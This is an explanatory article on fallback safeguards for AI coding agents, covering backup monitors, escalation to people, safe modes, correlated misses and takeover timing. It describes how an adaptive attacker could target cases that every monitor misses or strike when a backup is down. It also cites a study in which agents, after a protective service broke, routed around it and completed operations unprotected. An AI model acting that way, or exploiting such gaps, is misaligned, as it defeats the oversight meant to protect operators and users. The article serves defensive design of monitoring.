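# Fallback layers in AI safety: how well backups work when the first defence fails

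## What a fallback layer is and when it is called on

A fallback layer is a safeguard that operates only when another safeguard, the primary defence, has failed, has become unavailable or gives an uncertain result. In normal operation, the primary defence handles every case. Chemical plants and aircraft have used this arrangement for decades, and builders of AI systems have adopted it. In their version, an automated check monitors what a model does, and the fallback is a second check, a weaker model, a person, or a rule that stops the work.

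A demand is an occasion that actually requires the fallback. The term comes from industrial safety engineering, where *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a demand as a predefined state or event that requires a response from a safety function. Its example is a flare system, which burns off gas when a plant has to release pressure. When the pressure reaches a set point, which is assumed to happen two to five times a year, a sensor and a logic unit open a valve. If the valve stays shut, the pressure climbs a little further and a purely mechanical element opens by itself. For two pressure peaks a year, the calculation allows the valve system to fail in at most 5 peaks out of 1,000, so the mechanical element would face a demand about once a century. Such rare use gives little evidence of how reliable a device is.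 Engineers rate such devices by their probability of failure on demand, which *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* (Lundteigen and Rausand) defines as the chance that the device cannot perform its safety function if a demand occurs.

For an AI example, suppose a company uses a language model as a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands in a software project. The primary defence is a second model, the monitor, which reads each risky command and part of the session before the command runs, then decides whether to allow or block it. Similar products are already in daily use. In Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, a classifier model reviews most shell commands and network operations by default, while most file reads and most edits inside the project go through without review.

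### Retry, failover and fallback

If the monitor does not answer, the tool could send it the same request again (a retry), send the request to another server running the same monitor (a failover), or ask a person (a fallback). Jacob Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer who advises against fallbacks where there is any alternative, defines a failover as repeating the activity on a different copy, and a fallback as using a different mechanism to reach the same result. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *failover* more loosely as any automatic switch to a redundant or standby system, which could include a different mechanism. Gabrielson's narrower definition is more useful here because copies and different mechanisms fix different faults.

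A retry fixes a dropped connection, and a failover fixes a dead server. Neither helps if the monitor wrongly rates a dangerous command as harmless, because every copy of the monitor will make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles, says that replicated components in general remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in components built by machine learning. Components that use different algorithms or sensors share fewer ways of failing.

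The line between a fallback and a failover is not sharp. Claude Code's classifier, which checks the agent's actions, normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, if that model is unavailable, the classifier uses the session's own model, or an Opus model if the session runs on the larger Fable. So unless the session runs on Fable, the same model then proposes the actions and checks them. One could call this a fallback, because the model has changed, or something close to a failover, because the task has not. The label matters less than how many weaknesses the replacement shares with the model it replaces and, in this case, with the agent it checks.

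### Four kinds of fallback for a coding agent

A backup monitor is a second automated check on the agent's actions or outputs. It might be another language model or a list of forbidden commands, which is cruder but fails in quite different ways. Claude Code has a language model as a backup. Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the session, and if they turn out not to be doing so, Claude Code goes back to sending its own classifier requests.

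A trusted model is a fallback that replaces the agent itself and leaves the check on the agent in place. When the company suspects trouble, it swaps the strong model for another, usually weaker, that it judges safe enough to carry on. The engineering precedent is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to the problem of trying out new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines. A high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety runs the machine, a safe controller stands by, and a monitor decides when to switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that engineers disagree about how much proof the standby needs. Some require extensive verification of the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic, so that the complex controller does not need it. Others do not rely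 on the backup being verified. The analogy with AI is weakest on this question of proof, because an engineer can sometimes verify a simple controller mathematically, whereas a developer trusts a weaker language model because of its test results and its lesser abilities.

Escalation hands the decision to a human. When Claude Code's classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the tool pauses automatic review and asks the user to approve actions by hand. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the equivalent feature in the company's coding tool, Codex, which leaves more to the agent. After a denial, the agent must either find a materially safer way to do the job or stop and ask the user.

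The remaining kind is a safe mode, a reduced way of operating that ought to be harmless while somebody deals with the fault. The crudest version stops the system completely. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, proposes a milder version in which an agent that behaves anomalously switches to read-only or search-only operation, and any suspect tool or data source is quarantined until someone has validated it. Its example is a hospital assistant that tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's list. The assistant can no longer send new queries or change data, but it can still summarise the charts it had permission to read. Under the same approach, the coding agent could still read the project and explain the code, but it couldn't run anything.

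Designers combine checks in a control protocol, the set of rules that determine which checks an AI's actions pass through and what happens when a check raises an alarm or fails.

### Five steps that must all work

Even a good fallback protects nothing unless every step in a sequence works. Something must notice the fault, the case must pass to the fallback, and the fallback must be available, do its job, and keep doing it until normal service returns.

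A missing verdict from the agent's monitor is easy to notice, but a wrong one is close to impossible to notice. When no verdict arrives, the tool can often detect the reason as well. Anthropic's error guide lists rate limits, overload, server errors, time-outs and failed connections. But when the monitor returns "allow" for a command that will wipe a database, the answer looks like any other "allow". No error occurs that could serve as the trigger, which is the signal or rule that hands a case to the fallback. A designer who wants protection against wrong verdicts as well as missing ones therefore needs another trigger, such as low confidence in the verdict, the stakes of the command, or random selection of some approved actions for a second look.

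The rules for handing over to a fallback can leave gaps. When Claude Code's classifier cannot check an action, whether a person sees it depends on the reason. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, the action goes to the user. If a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request, the tool denies the action, and no person sees it unless the user steps in, because that denial does not count towards the three or twenty that would bring in a person.

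The fallback also has to be available when it is called on. Escalation requires a person to be present, but many coding agents run overnight or inside automated pipelines. According to Anthropic's documentation, an unattended run "has no prompt to fall back to" unless its operator has set up another way to answer prompts, so the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with other work. A backup monitor can be unavailable because it runs at the same provider as the primary monitor, on the same account with the same usage limit, so one outage disables both. Such an outage is known as a common cause, meaning a single event or shared weakness that disables the primary defence and the fallback together.

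People usually test the step in which the fallback performs its task. At this step, a backup monitor has received the command and judges it correctly or incorrectly, or a human reads the prompt and approves or refuses.

Less attention goes to whether a fallback can keep working for as long as it is needed. A reviewer may cope with the first ten escalations but not the next two hundred, and a weaker model may manage an afternoon's work but not a week's. Claude Code and Codex both limit how long an agent can continue when review is failing or repeatedly denying its actions. When its servers do the reviewing, Claude Code stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or ten within the last fifty reviews. How the fallback ends also matters. Once Claude Code has paused automatic review, approving the prompted action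 switches it on again, even if nobody has found out what was wrong.

The sequence works only if all five steps succeed, so each step adds a chance of failure. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about 77% of the time.

### Fail open and fail closed

Suppose the agent tries to delete a directory, and the monitor times out before giving a verdict. The tool still has to handle the command. Letting the deletion run is called failing open, and blocking it is called failing closed.

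Products differ in what they do when a safety check fails. Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it denies an action when the server gives no verdict on it. Cursor, another coding tool, has the opposite default for checking scripts that users write themselves. According to its manual page *Hooks*, the agent's action proceeds if such a script crashes. To make a crash, a time-out or garbled output block the action, users have to switch on the "failClosed" option, which the manual recommends for security-critical checks.

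MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes failing open to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. The entry warns that, at the least, administrators get a false sense of security. Still, the wish is reasonable, because a check that fails closed stops harmless work along with the dangerous kind, and during a long outage it gives users a reason to turn the check off. Anthropic's own advice for repeated missing verdicts includes leaving automatic review and approving the actions by hand. Blocking can also do harm, since an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

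A system can also fail open without anyone configuring it to. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studied what agents do when a protective service they are supposed to call breaks down. It found that after the error message, agents sometimes planned a new route and carried out the operation without the protection. The agent still completed its task in 78% of these cases, so an operator who counts completed tasks would record most of them as successes. The wording of the tool's failure message may therefore matter. Codex reports time-outs separately from denials, with a message that a time-out alone does not prove an action unsafe. That is accurate, but the tool still has to block the action itself, because the message gives the agent no verdict to obey.

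### Why an ordinary test score can mislead

Suppose the company tests its backup monitor on a thousand dangerous commands and it catches 900. In use, the backup will probably catch less than 90% of the dangerous commands it receives, because it will receive only those the primary monitor missed. These are likely to be harder to catch than the test commands, which were drawn from dangerous commands in general. They may be disguised, or their danger may depend on something neither monitor can see. A fallback should therefore be judged by its conditional miss rate, the share of cases it misses among those the primary defence has already missed.

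A backup can catch a much smaller share of the cases the first layer misses than of all cases. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 (about 5%), compared with nearly 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. So the human check was about a third as effective on the commands the classifier missed, where a second layer would have been useful. However, six cases is a small number, and the testers were clicking through routine prompts, without the warning that a real escalation might carry.

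The conditions a fallback works under can change, as well as the cases it handles. In the same study, the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A fallback tends to be used when something has already gone wrong, traffic is high, parts are missing and people are tired or rushed. A test on a quiet day has none of these conditions. Because a fallback is rarely used, its faults also stay hidden. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, warns that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work." A proper stress test would recreate the load, time pressure and missing parts of a real failure.

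Evidence about fallbacks is scattered over several fields. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much protection follows from given assumptions, but not to check whether those assumptions hold. Engineers who break software on purpose can observe the whole sequence from fault to fallback, but only for the faults they thought of. Measurements on pairs of AI checks come closest to the conditional miss rate, and experiments on people measure how well someone takes over at short notice. Large records of fallbacks being called on in real use come from older technology, such as emergency generators and spacecraft, and apply only in part to AI. AI companies' accounts of how their own systems switch to a fallback are more directly relevant, but they cover design more than results. Incident investigators trace how each step failed, but because they start from failures, their findings can't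 be used to estimate how often fallbacks succeed.

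## What probability theory says about rarely used backups

A backup can already be broken when it is needed, miss the same cases as the primary defence, or take over too late. Engineers can model each failure with little more than school mathematics. With ordinary-looking inputs, these models predict that backups will be a good deal less reliable than most people would guess.

### Faults that stay hidden until the next test

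A backup monitor that handles no traffic can break without anyone noticing. For example, its access key may expire, or an update may change the format of the commands it reads. Software does not wear out the way a pump does. In *Modeling software design diversity*, a review of research on building the same program more than once, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that software faults either date from the original design or arrive with later changes. So how often an idle AI check develops faults depends mostly on how often people change it or the systems around it.

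Call this rate λ, in faults per day. The operator tests the backup every T days and immediately repairs whatever the test reveals. Just after a test, the backup works. After t days, the chance that a fault has arrived is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line from zero to λT, and its average over the interval is half the final value:

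mean unavailability ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With one fault per thousand days (λ = 0.001) and a test every 30 days, the backup is not working 1.5% of the time. If demands are equally likely at any moment, its probability of failure on demand is also 1.5%.

This is a standard result. Lundteigen and Rausand teach simplified formulas of this kind in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the same average over the test interval, on the condition that the system is as good as new after each test.

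A perfect test of a backup is hard to achieve. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, it must take place under the same conditions as a real demand and reveal every hidden dangerous fault. Sending a backup monitor one harmless command under light load confirms that it is switched on, but cannot reveal faults that appear only under heavy load or in a very long session. Lundteigen (2007) adds a separate term to the calculation for such faults, because they are revealed only by a real demand and not by any functional test.

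Engineers call the share of hidden faults that a test can reveal its coverage, C. The remaining faults build up until somebody replaces or overhauls the backup after a much longer period, L. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, adds the two parts together:

mean unavailability ≈ C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

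If the fault rate and the monthly test stay the same, but the test reveals only 80% of faults and the rest stay hidden for three years, the average chance that the backup is faulty rises to about 12%, eight times the figure for a perfect test. The faults the test can reveal contribute 1.2%, and the others contribute 0.2 × 0.001 × 1,095/2, or about 11%. (The straight-line approximation is a little high over three years, and the exact total is nearer 11%.) The chance that the backup contains a fault no test has revealed grows over time, reaching about 20% by the end of the third year.

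The formula is useful mainly for deciding what to improve. Running the same test every week instead of every month lowers the total only from about 12% to about 11%, because it reduces only the smaller term. Keeping the monthly schedule but raising the coverage to 95% lowers the total to about 4%. Adding a full rehearsal once a year that exposes everything the monthly test cannot would bring it to just under 5%.

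### When both checks work and miss the same case

A backup in perfect order can still let a dangerous command through. Let p₁ be the share of dangerous commands the primary monitor misses and p₂ the share the backup misses when somebody tests it on all of them. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss a share p₁p₂. In general the answer is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

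where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of misses. This formula is only the definition of correlation rearranged, so it contains no theory of why checks fail together. It does make clear how much a modest correlation costs.

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous commands and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1% of those commands. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, both miss 3.7%, so the backup misses 37% of the commands that the primary misses. For two checks with the same miss rate p, this conditional miss rate is p + ρ(1 − p). If a developer reduces each monitor's miss rate to 1% but the correlation stays at 0.3, the conditional miss rate falls only to about 31%. Better checks still help because fewer commands get past the first one, but the backup's conditional miss rate cannot fall below ρ.

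A small correlation ρ between two layers' misses can still mean that they overlap as much as possible. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of checks on AI agents' actions, gives the upper limit on ρ when the two miss rates differ. If the primary misses 2% and the backup 20%, the limit is 0.29, and at that value the backup misses every command that the primary missed. A reader of a test report might well take a correlation of 0.29 as good news, but would be much less likely to misread a conditional miss rate of 100%.

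### Hard cases are enough to make checks fail together

Two checks built by separate teams, with no shared code and no contact, will not in general fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. Software engineers tried this approach from the 1970s onwards, hoping the failures would be independent.

Their model starts from a large imaginary population of programs that competent people might write for the same task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which one can think of as the difficulty of x. Now draw two programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the figure that matters is the average over all inputs:

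P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Two teams can work in isolation and still produce programs that fail together, because both teams find the same inputs hard.

Suppose that 90% of dangerous commands are easy to detect and 10% are hard. Each monitor misses 1% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so on its own it misses 5.9% of all dangerous commands. The counts for 10,000 dangerous commands are as follows.

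| Kind of command | Number | Missed by the first monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 | about 1 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 590 | about 251 |

The second monitor misses 251 of the 590 commands that reach it, or about 42.5%, although it misses only 5.9% of dangerous commands in general. It is working normally, but the first monitor has already filtered out nearly all of the easy cases, so hard ones make up 85% of the commands that reach the second monitor, compared with 10% of the original set. If the two monitors' misses were independent, about 35 commands would have got past both, a seventh of the actual number.

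The same arithmetic shows which improvements to a backup are worth making. If the developer eliminates all of the backup's misses on easy commands, its overall miss rate on the ordinary test falls from 5.9% to 5%, but only one fewer command gets past both monitors. If the developer instead reduces the miss rate on hard commands from 50% to 40%, about fifty fewer get past both.

Even when programs rarely fail, backups can help much less than they would if failures were independent. In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assume that no program fails on almost 99% of inputs, and that even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. A single program then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five such programs voting by majority would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed spread of difficulty, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs.

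Experiments from the same period agree with the theory. Littlewood and colleagues describe the best-known, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately developed versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A 1985 experiment was closer to a fallback, with a second version running after a check had rejected the first one's output. This prevented about 70% of the failures that the first version would have caused alone. Extra versions clearly helped in both experiments, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

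Assuming separate development is optimistic for AI checks. Two monitors built on language models from the same company, trained on much of the same text, are hardly independent. They may share mistakes on cases that another team's monitor would handle easily, and these would add to the mistakes they share because some cases are harder than others.

### Choosing a backup with different weaknesses

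Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that one difficulty function describes them both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption. They considered forced diversity, in which a manager requires the two teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the result becomes

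P(both fail) = (average of θA)(average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. If the inputs that defeat one method tend to be easy for the other, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

A change to the example with hard and easy commands shows this. The second monitor is now of a different kind, perhaps a set of rules about which files and databases an agent may touch. It misses 1% of the commands that are hard for the first monitor and 6.4% of the others, so it also misses 5.9% overall. Of the 590 commands the first monitor missed, the new backup misses about 11, or less than 2%. The monitor it replaced missed 42.5% of them, although both have the same score on the ordinary test.

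A check with a clearly worse overall test score can also be the better fallback. One that misses 10% of the easy commands and 20% of the hard ones misses 11% overall, nearly twice as many as the original backup. But it misses about 18% of the commands that the first monitor let through, which is fewer than the original backup misses.

The numbers in these examples were chosen to illustrate the point, and real checks may not behave this way. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative in another data set, which they call rather contrived. They conclude that nobody could justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They also warn that a very different method can be so much less reliable that the pair is worse than two versions built by the better method. They do think it reasonable to assume that two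 methods will always differ somewhat, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's formula the pessimistic end of the range for checks of a given quality. This is consistent with measurements on AI checks, where Yang found much less overlap between a rule list and a language model than between two language models.

Diversity can also shrink after the checks are built. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. An AI developer runs this risk by training both monitors on the same collection of every dangerous command that got through. Both monitors' scores will rise, but their training will share any gaps in the collection.

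### One event that disables both

A common cause, such as a provider's outage, can disable both monitors no matter how easy the command is. Reliability engineers describe this risk with the beta factor, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause also disables the other channels.

Suppose that 5% of the primary monitor's outages come from events that also disable the backup (β = 0.05), and that for reasons of its own the backup is out of action 1.5% of the time. When the primary goes down, the chance that the backup is unavailable is

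β + (1 − β) × 0.015 ≈ 6.4%

More frequent tests could reduce the 1.5% to almost nothing, but the backup would still be unavailable in 5% of outages. Only separating the two monitors reduces β, for example by giving the backup a different provider, account, network or power supply. If the monitors share an account, β is close to 1 for outages caused by that account's usage limit.

Engineers estimate such shares for hardware from long service records. Using a related model, Degonish (2026) estimates in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* that the common-cause share for pairs of emergency diesel generators is about 0.3% to 1.6%, depending on the type of failure and the analyst's assumption about how plants test the generators. These figures are a poor guide for AI developers, because two software services on one cloud platform lack the separation that two generators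 at a nuclear plant have.

The beta factor and the difficulty models imply different remedies. Moving the backup to another provider can keep one outage from taking down both monitors, but the backup also needs different methods to catch harmful commands that the first monitor misclassifies as harmless.

### Taking over while recovery is still possible

In many systems, when the backup takes over also matters, because the primary can create a situation from which no backup could recover. The Simplex architecture, in which a simple safe controller backs up a complex one, addresses this problem.

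The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the underlying principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". His 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but nobody has been able to verify it, while the other is slow and has a proof of correctness. The system runs the fast program first, and a small verified component checks that the output is in order and that no item has changed or disappeared. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correct list and usually gets it quickly.

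Sorting is a convenient case because the answer is easy to check. With an aircraft controller, there may be no way to tell whether the next command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft after the complex controller's command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts it. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008.

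A limited budget is another reason to keep the backup simple. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, assumes that a program's failure rate rises with its complexity and falls with the effort spent on it. If a program that receives the whole budget fails on average once in ten years, it has a 90% chance of getting through its first year. Three full versions that vote by majority, with a third of the budget each, have only an 83% chance, because each version is much less reliable. If nine tenths of the budget goes to the main program and one tenth to a backup that is a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them works through the year is 99%. This last figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them never fails.

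When to switch to the backup depends on how much room the backup needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses the example of a car driving towards a wall. The car satisfies the safety rule as long as it has not hit the wall, but if it is two feet away at 100 miles an hour, a collision is already inevitable. A monitor that waits until the rule is broken, or nearly broken, will apply the brakes too late. The monitor has to recognise the larger set of states from which the brakes cannot stop the car in time.

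The car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. If the emergency brake acts instantly, the monitor can leave the primary controller in charge until the wall is 40 metres away.

If there is a delay r between when the switch should happen and when the brakes take effect, the distance becomes vr + v²/2a. A delay of 1.5 seconds adds 30 metres, so the switch has to come at 70 metres. If the designer forgot the delay and set the switch at 40 metres, the car would have only 10 metres left when braking began and would hit the wall at about 62 km/h. A test of the brakes alone would have found nothing wrong.

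The 70-metre figure assumes that the car holds a steady speed during the delay. If a faulty controller instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes take over, the car needs about 85 metres. A safe switching point therefore depends on the worst thing the primary controller can do during the delay, as well as on the quality of the backup.

Switching earlier also makes the backup interrupt many situations that the primary would have handled. The designers of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system had to settle this trade-off with pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a study they used, in which pilots dived towards the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. With less time than that left, an alert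 pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

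To decide when to switch to the backup, later runtime assurance systems can use a set of recoverable states that engineers worked out in advance, or repeatedly simulate, while running, what would happen if the backup took over now. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* takes the second approach for two drones that must not collide, computing at each moment the states the system could reach under its backup controller. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but its errors can grow as it predicts further ahead. Both approaches need the backup to bring the system to a safe state. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup may have to fly it in circles.

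A coding agent has something like a stopping distance too. If it deletes files while a recent copy exists, a trusted model or a person can restore them later. No fallback can restore them once the agent has deleted the copy as well, so the switch to a fallback has to come before that second command. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer an alert and the agent runs a command every ten seconds, it will have run sixty more commands before the answer arrives. Making the agent wait prevents this but delays its work by ten minutes. Engineers can use physics to calculate how far a car will travel under braking, but nobody has comparable equations for what a software agent's actions will do to a company's systems, so the safety margin can't be calculated in the same way.

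### Where the numbers would have to come from

The assumptions in these models are usually harder to justify than the results are to calculate. The fault rate of an idle backup is difficult to observe because faults may not show until the backup is tested or used. Coverage, the share of faults that a test reveals, is even harder to estimate because it requires counting the faults that the test missed.

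Showing that a backup is reliable by direct observation takes a great many demands. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the chance of n demands without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about n = 4,600. A backup that faces two real demands a year would need about 2,300 years to reach that number. Artificial demands can make up the shortfall, but only if they resemble real ones, and the same requirement makes hidden faults hard to test for.

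Measuring the conditional miss rate takes many dangerous commands, because only those that the primary missed count towards it. In the example with easy and hard commands, a developer has to run about 1,700 dangerous commands through the primary to collect 100 that it misses. If the primary improves until it misses 0.5%, the developer needs 20,000, so improving the primary is likely to leave developers knowing less about the backup.

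Difficulty is nearly impossible to measure for a single input because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating θ(x) would take a large number of independently developed programs, which no ordinary project has. The theorems also describe averages over all the programs a development method might produce. In the Knight and Leveson data, the majority systems were much better than single versions on average, but some were considerably worse than some single versions. A company has one particular pair of checks, and it cannot tell from the average over all the pairs it might have built whether its own pair works well.

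All these averages assume that cases arrive without regard to the defences, but an intelligent attacker chooses cases to get past them. In the example with easy and hard commands, 2.5% of dangerous commands get past both monitors, but an attacker who sends only hard ones gets past both 25% of the time. If blocked attempts have no consequences, an attacker who tries ten different hard commands has a 94% chance of getting at least one through, and a command that has worked once may well work again. An attacker who learns that the backup is out of action can also strike that day, when it hardly matters that the backup works 98.5% of the time. Yang's measurements used fixed sets of actions with no adapting attacker, and Yang warns deployers not to treat near-independence on such sets as protection against attacks aimed at the cases that every layer misses.

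## Tests that break software on purpose

Backups are rarely needed, so some engineers test them by causing failures on purpose. They switch off a server, delay its answers or make it return errors, and watch how the rest of the system responds. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it to a live service. Companies that run large websites have the most experience with it, and engineers at one of them, Amazon, have concluded that most fallbacks are not worth having.

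### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Writing for Amazon, Jacob Gabrielson starts with the example of a program on a single computer. If the program requests memory and gets none, a backup routine finds it elsewhere, perhaps on a slower disk. A tester can easily make the first request fail, but the test does not reproduce the conditions on a customer's machine, where the request fails because memory has run out and everything else on the machine is short of memory too. The backup routine can also fail. Even if it works, it slows the program down and competes with other software for the same disk. Years may pass before any machine runs the routine, and by then the programmers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works.

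Gabrielson also asks why anyone would keep the primary if the backup were more reliable. The backup usually gives up something, such as speed, so the system switches to a worse way of working when something has already gone wrong.

Amazon's retail website had a fallback like this around 2001. The company had begun showing shipping speeds for every product. The web servers looked them up in a supply chain database, which could not keep up, partly because some pages listed 25 products or more. So the team gave each web server a cache, a separate program that stored the answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

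The fallback, in which web servers queried the database directly when a cache failed, worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The load locked up the database, and the whole site went down because the web servers' processes were all stuck waiting for it. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide until engineers fixed the problem. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

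The team had built the caches because the database could not handle the load, and then made the database the backup for the caches. A test on a few servers would not have exposed the mistake. Suppose the caches normally answered 95 of every 100 lookups, leaving five for the database. If 1% of the servers lost their caches, the database would receive about six of every 100. If all the servers lost them, it would receive all 100, twenty times its usual load.

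Amazon's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* describes the same thing happening among neighbours working from home during the pandemic. When their home internet provider had an outage, they switched to their phones, and the mobile network slowed down as well. For computers, the article recommends small random differences in the threshold at which each machine switches. This spreads out a sudden rush, but it would probably not have saved the database in 2001, which was too small for the full load however gradually it arrived.

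AI developers can make the same mistake with human reviewers. If a thousand coding agents lose their monitor at the same time, and each then sends reviewers one command every ten minutes, the reviewers receive 100 commands a minute.

Gabrielson prefers to put the effort into making the primary system more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program try again. Another option is to deliver data before anyone needs it. Amazon sends its cloud servers security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in supply does no harm.

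If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson advises running it all the time. The system sends requests to both mechanisms and picks between their answers at random. Gabrielson no longer calls this arrangement a fallback. Constant use cuts the time between tests in the hidden-fault formula to almost nothing. A backup monitor that judged a share of each day's ordinary commands would reveal an expired access key within minutes. However, nearly all of those commands would be harmless, so this would reveal little about which dangerous commands the monitor misses.

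### DoorDash's reply

Some companies still build and defend fallbacks. The food delivery company DoorDash has users who speak different languages, so its apps fetch translated text from a translation service. In *Improving Fault Tolerance with RPC Fallbacks in DoorDash's Microservices* (Gjoni, 2022), the company argues that retries and extra copies of a service do not help if a bug has reached every copy or if no copy can reach the database. DoorDash therefore regularly saves the translations as files in a separate storage system, and the apps' software reads those files if the service fails.

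Gjoni accepts that a fallback usually performs worse than the primary system, but considers slightly outdated translations better than none. The fallback must also be independent of the primary system.

This design avoids the worst feature of Amazon's, because the files are ready before anything fails and the storage system can serve many readers at once. It resembles Gabrielson's advice to deliver data early, so the two engineers disagree less than their articles suggest. The backup is not fully independent, because the translation service writes the files. If the service starts producing wrong text, the next backup will contain the same errors, although DoorDash keeps older versions that it can restore.

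Gjoni describes the design of DoorDash's fallback but reports no test of it and no outage in which it took over, so the article doesn't show how well it works. DoorDash can swap the primary and the fallback while the system is running. Gjoni presents this as a tool for long incidents, but a team could also use it to rehearse by making the fallback the primary for an hour every week.

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent would be a list of forbidden commands stored on the user's machine, which would still work if the model provider went down.

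### Error handling in the worst failures

Amazon's outage is one case, chosen because it went badly. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They read the reports, logs and code, and reproduced 73 of the failures. Of the 198, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data.

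All five systems were built to survive the loss of a component. Yet in 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error and then made it catastrophic by handling it wrongly. Such mishandling occurred in only 25% of the other failures.

Many of the mistakes were trivial. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code did nothing or only logged the error. In one case it contained a "TODO" note, and a rare restart left jobs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

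About a third involved harder problems. For example, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted this report without checking the blocks and marked good data as lost for everyone. A backup monitor could do similar damage if it raised false alarms and the control protocol shut down every agent in response.

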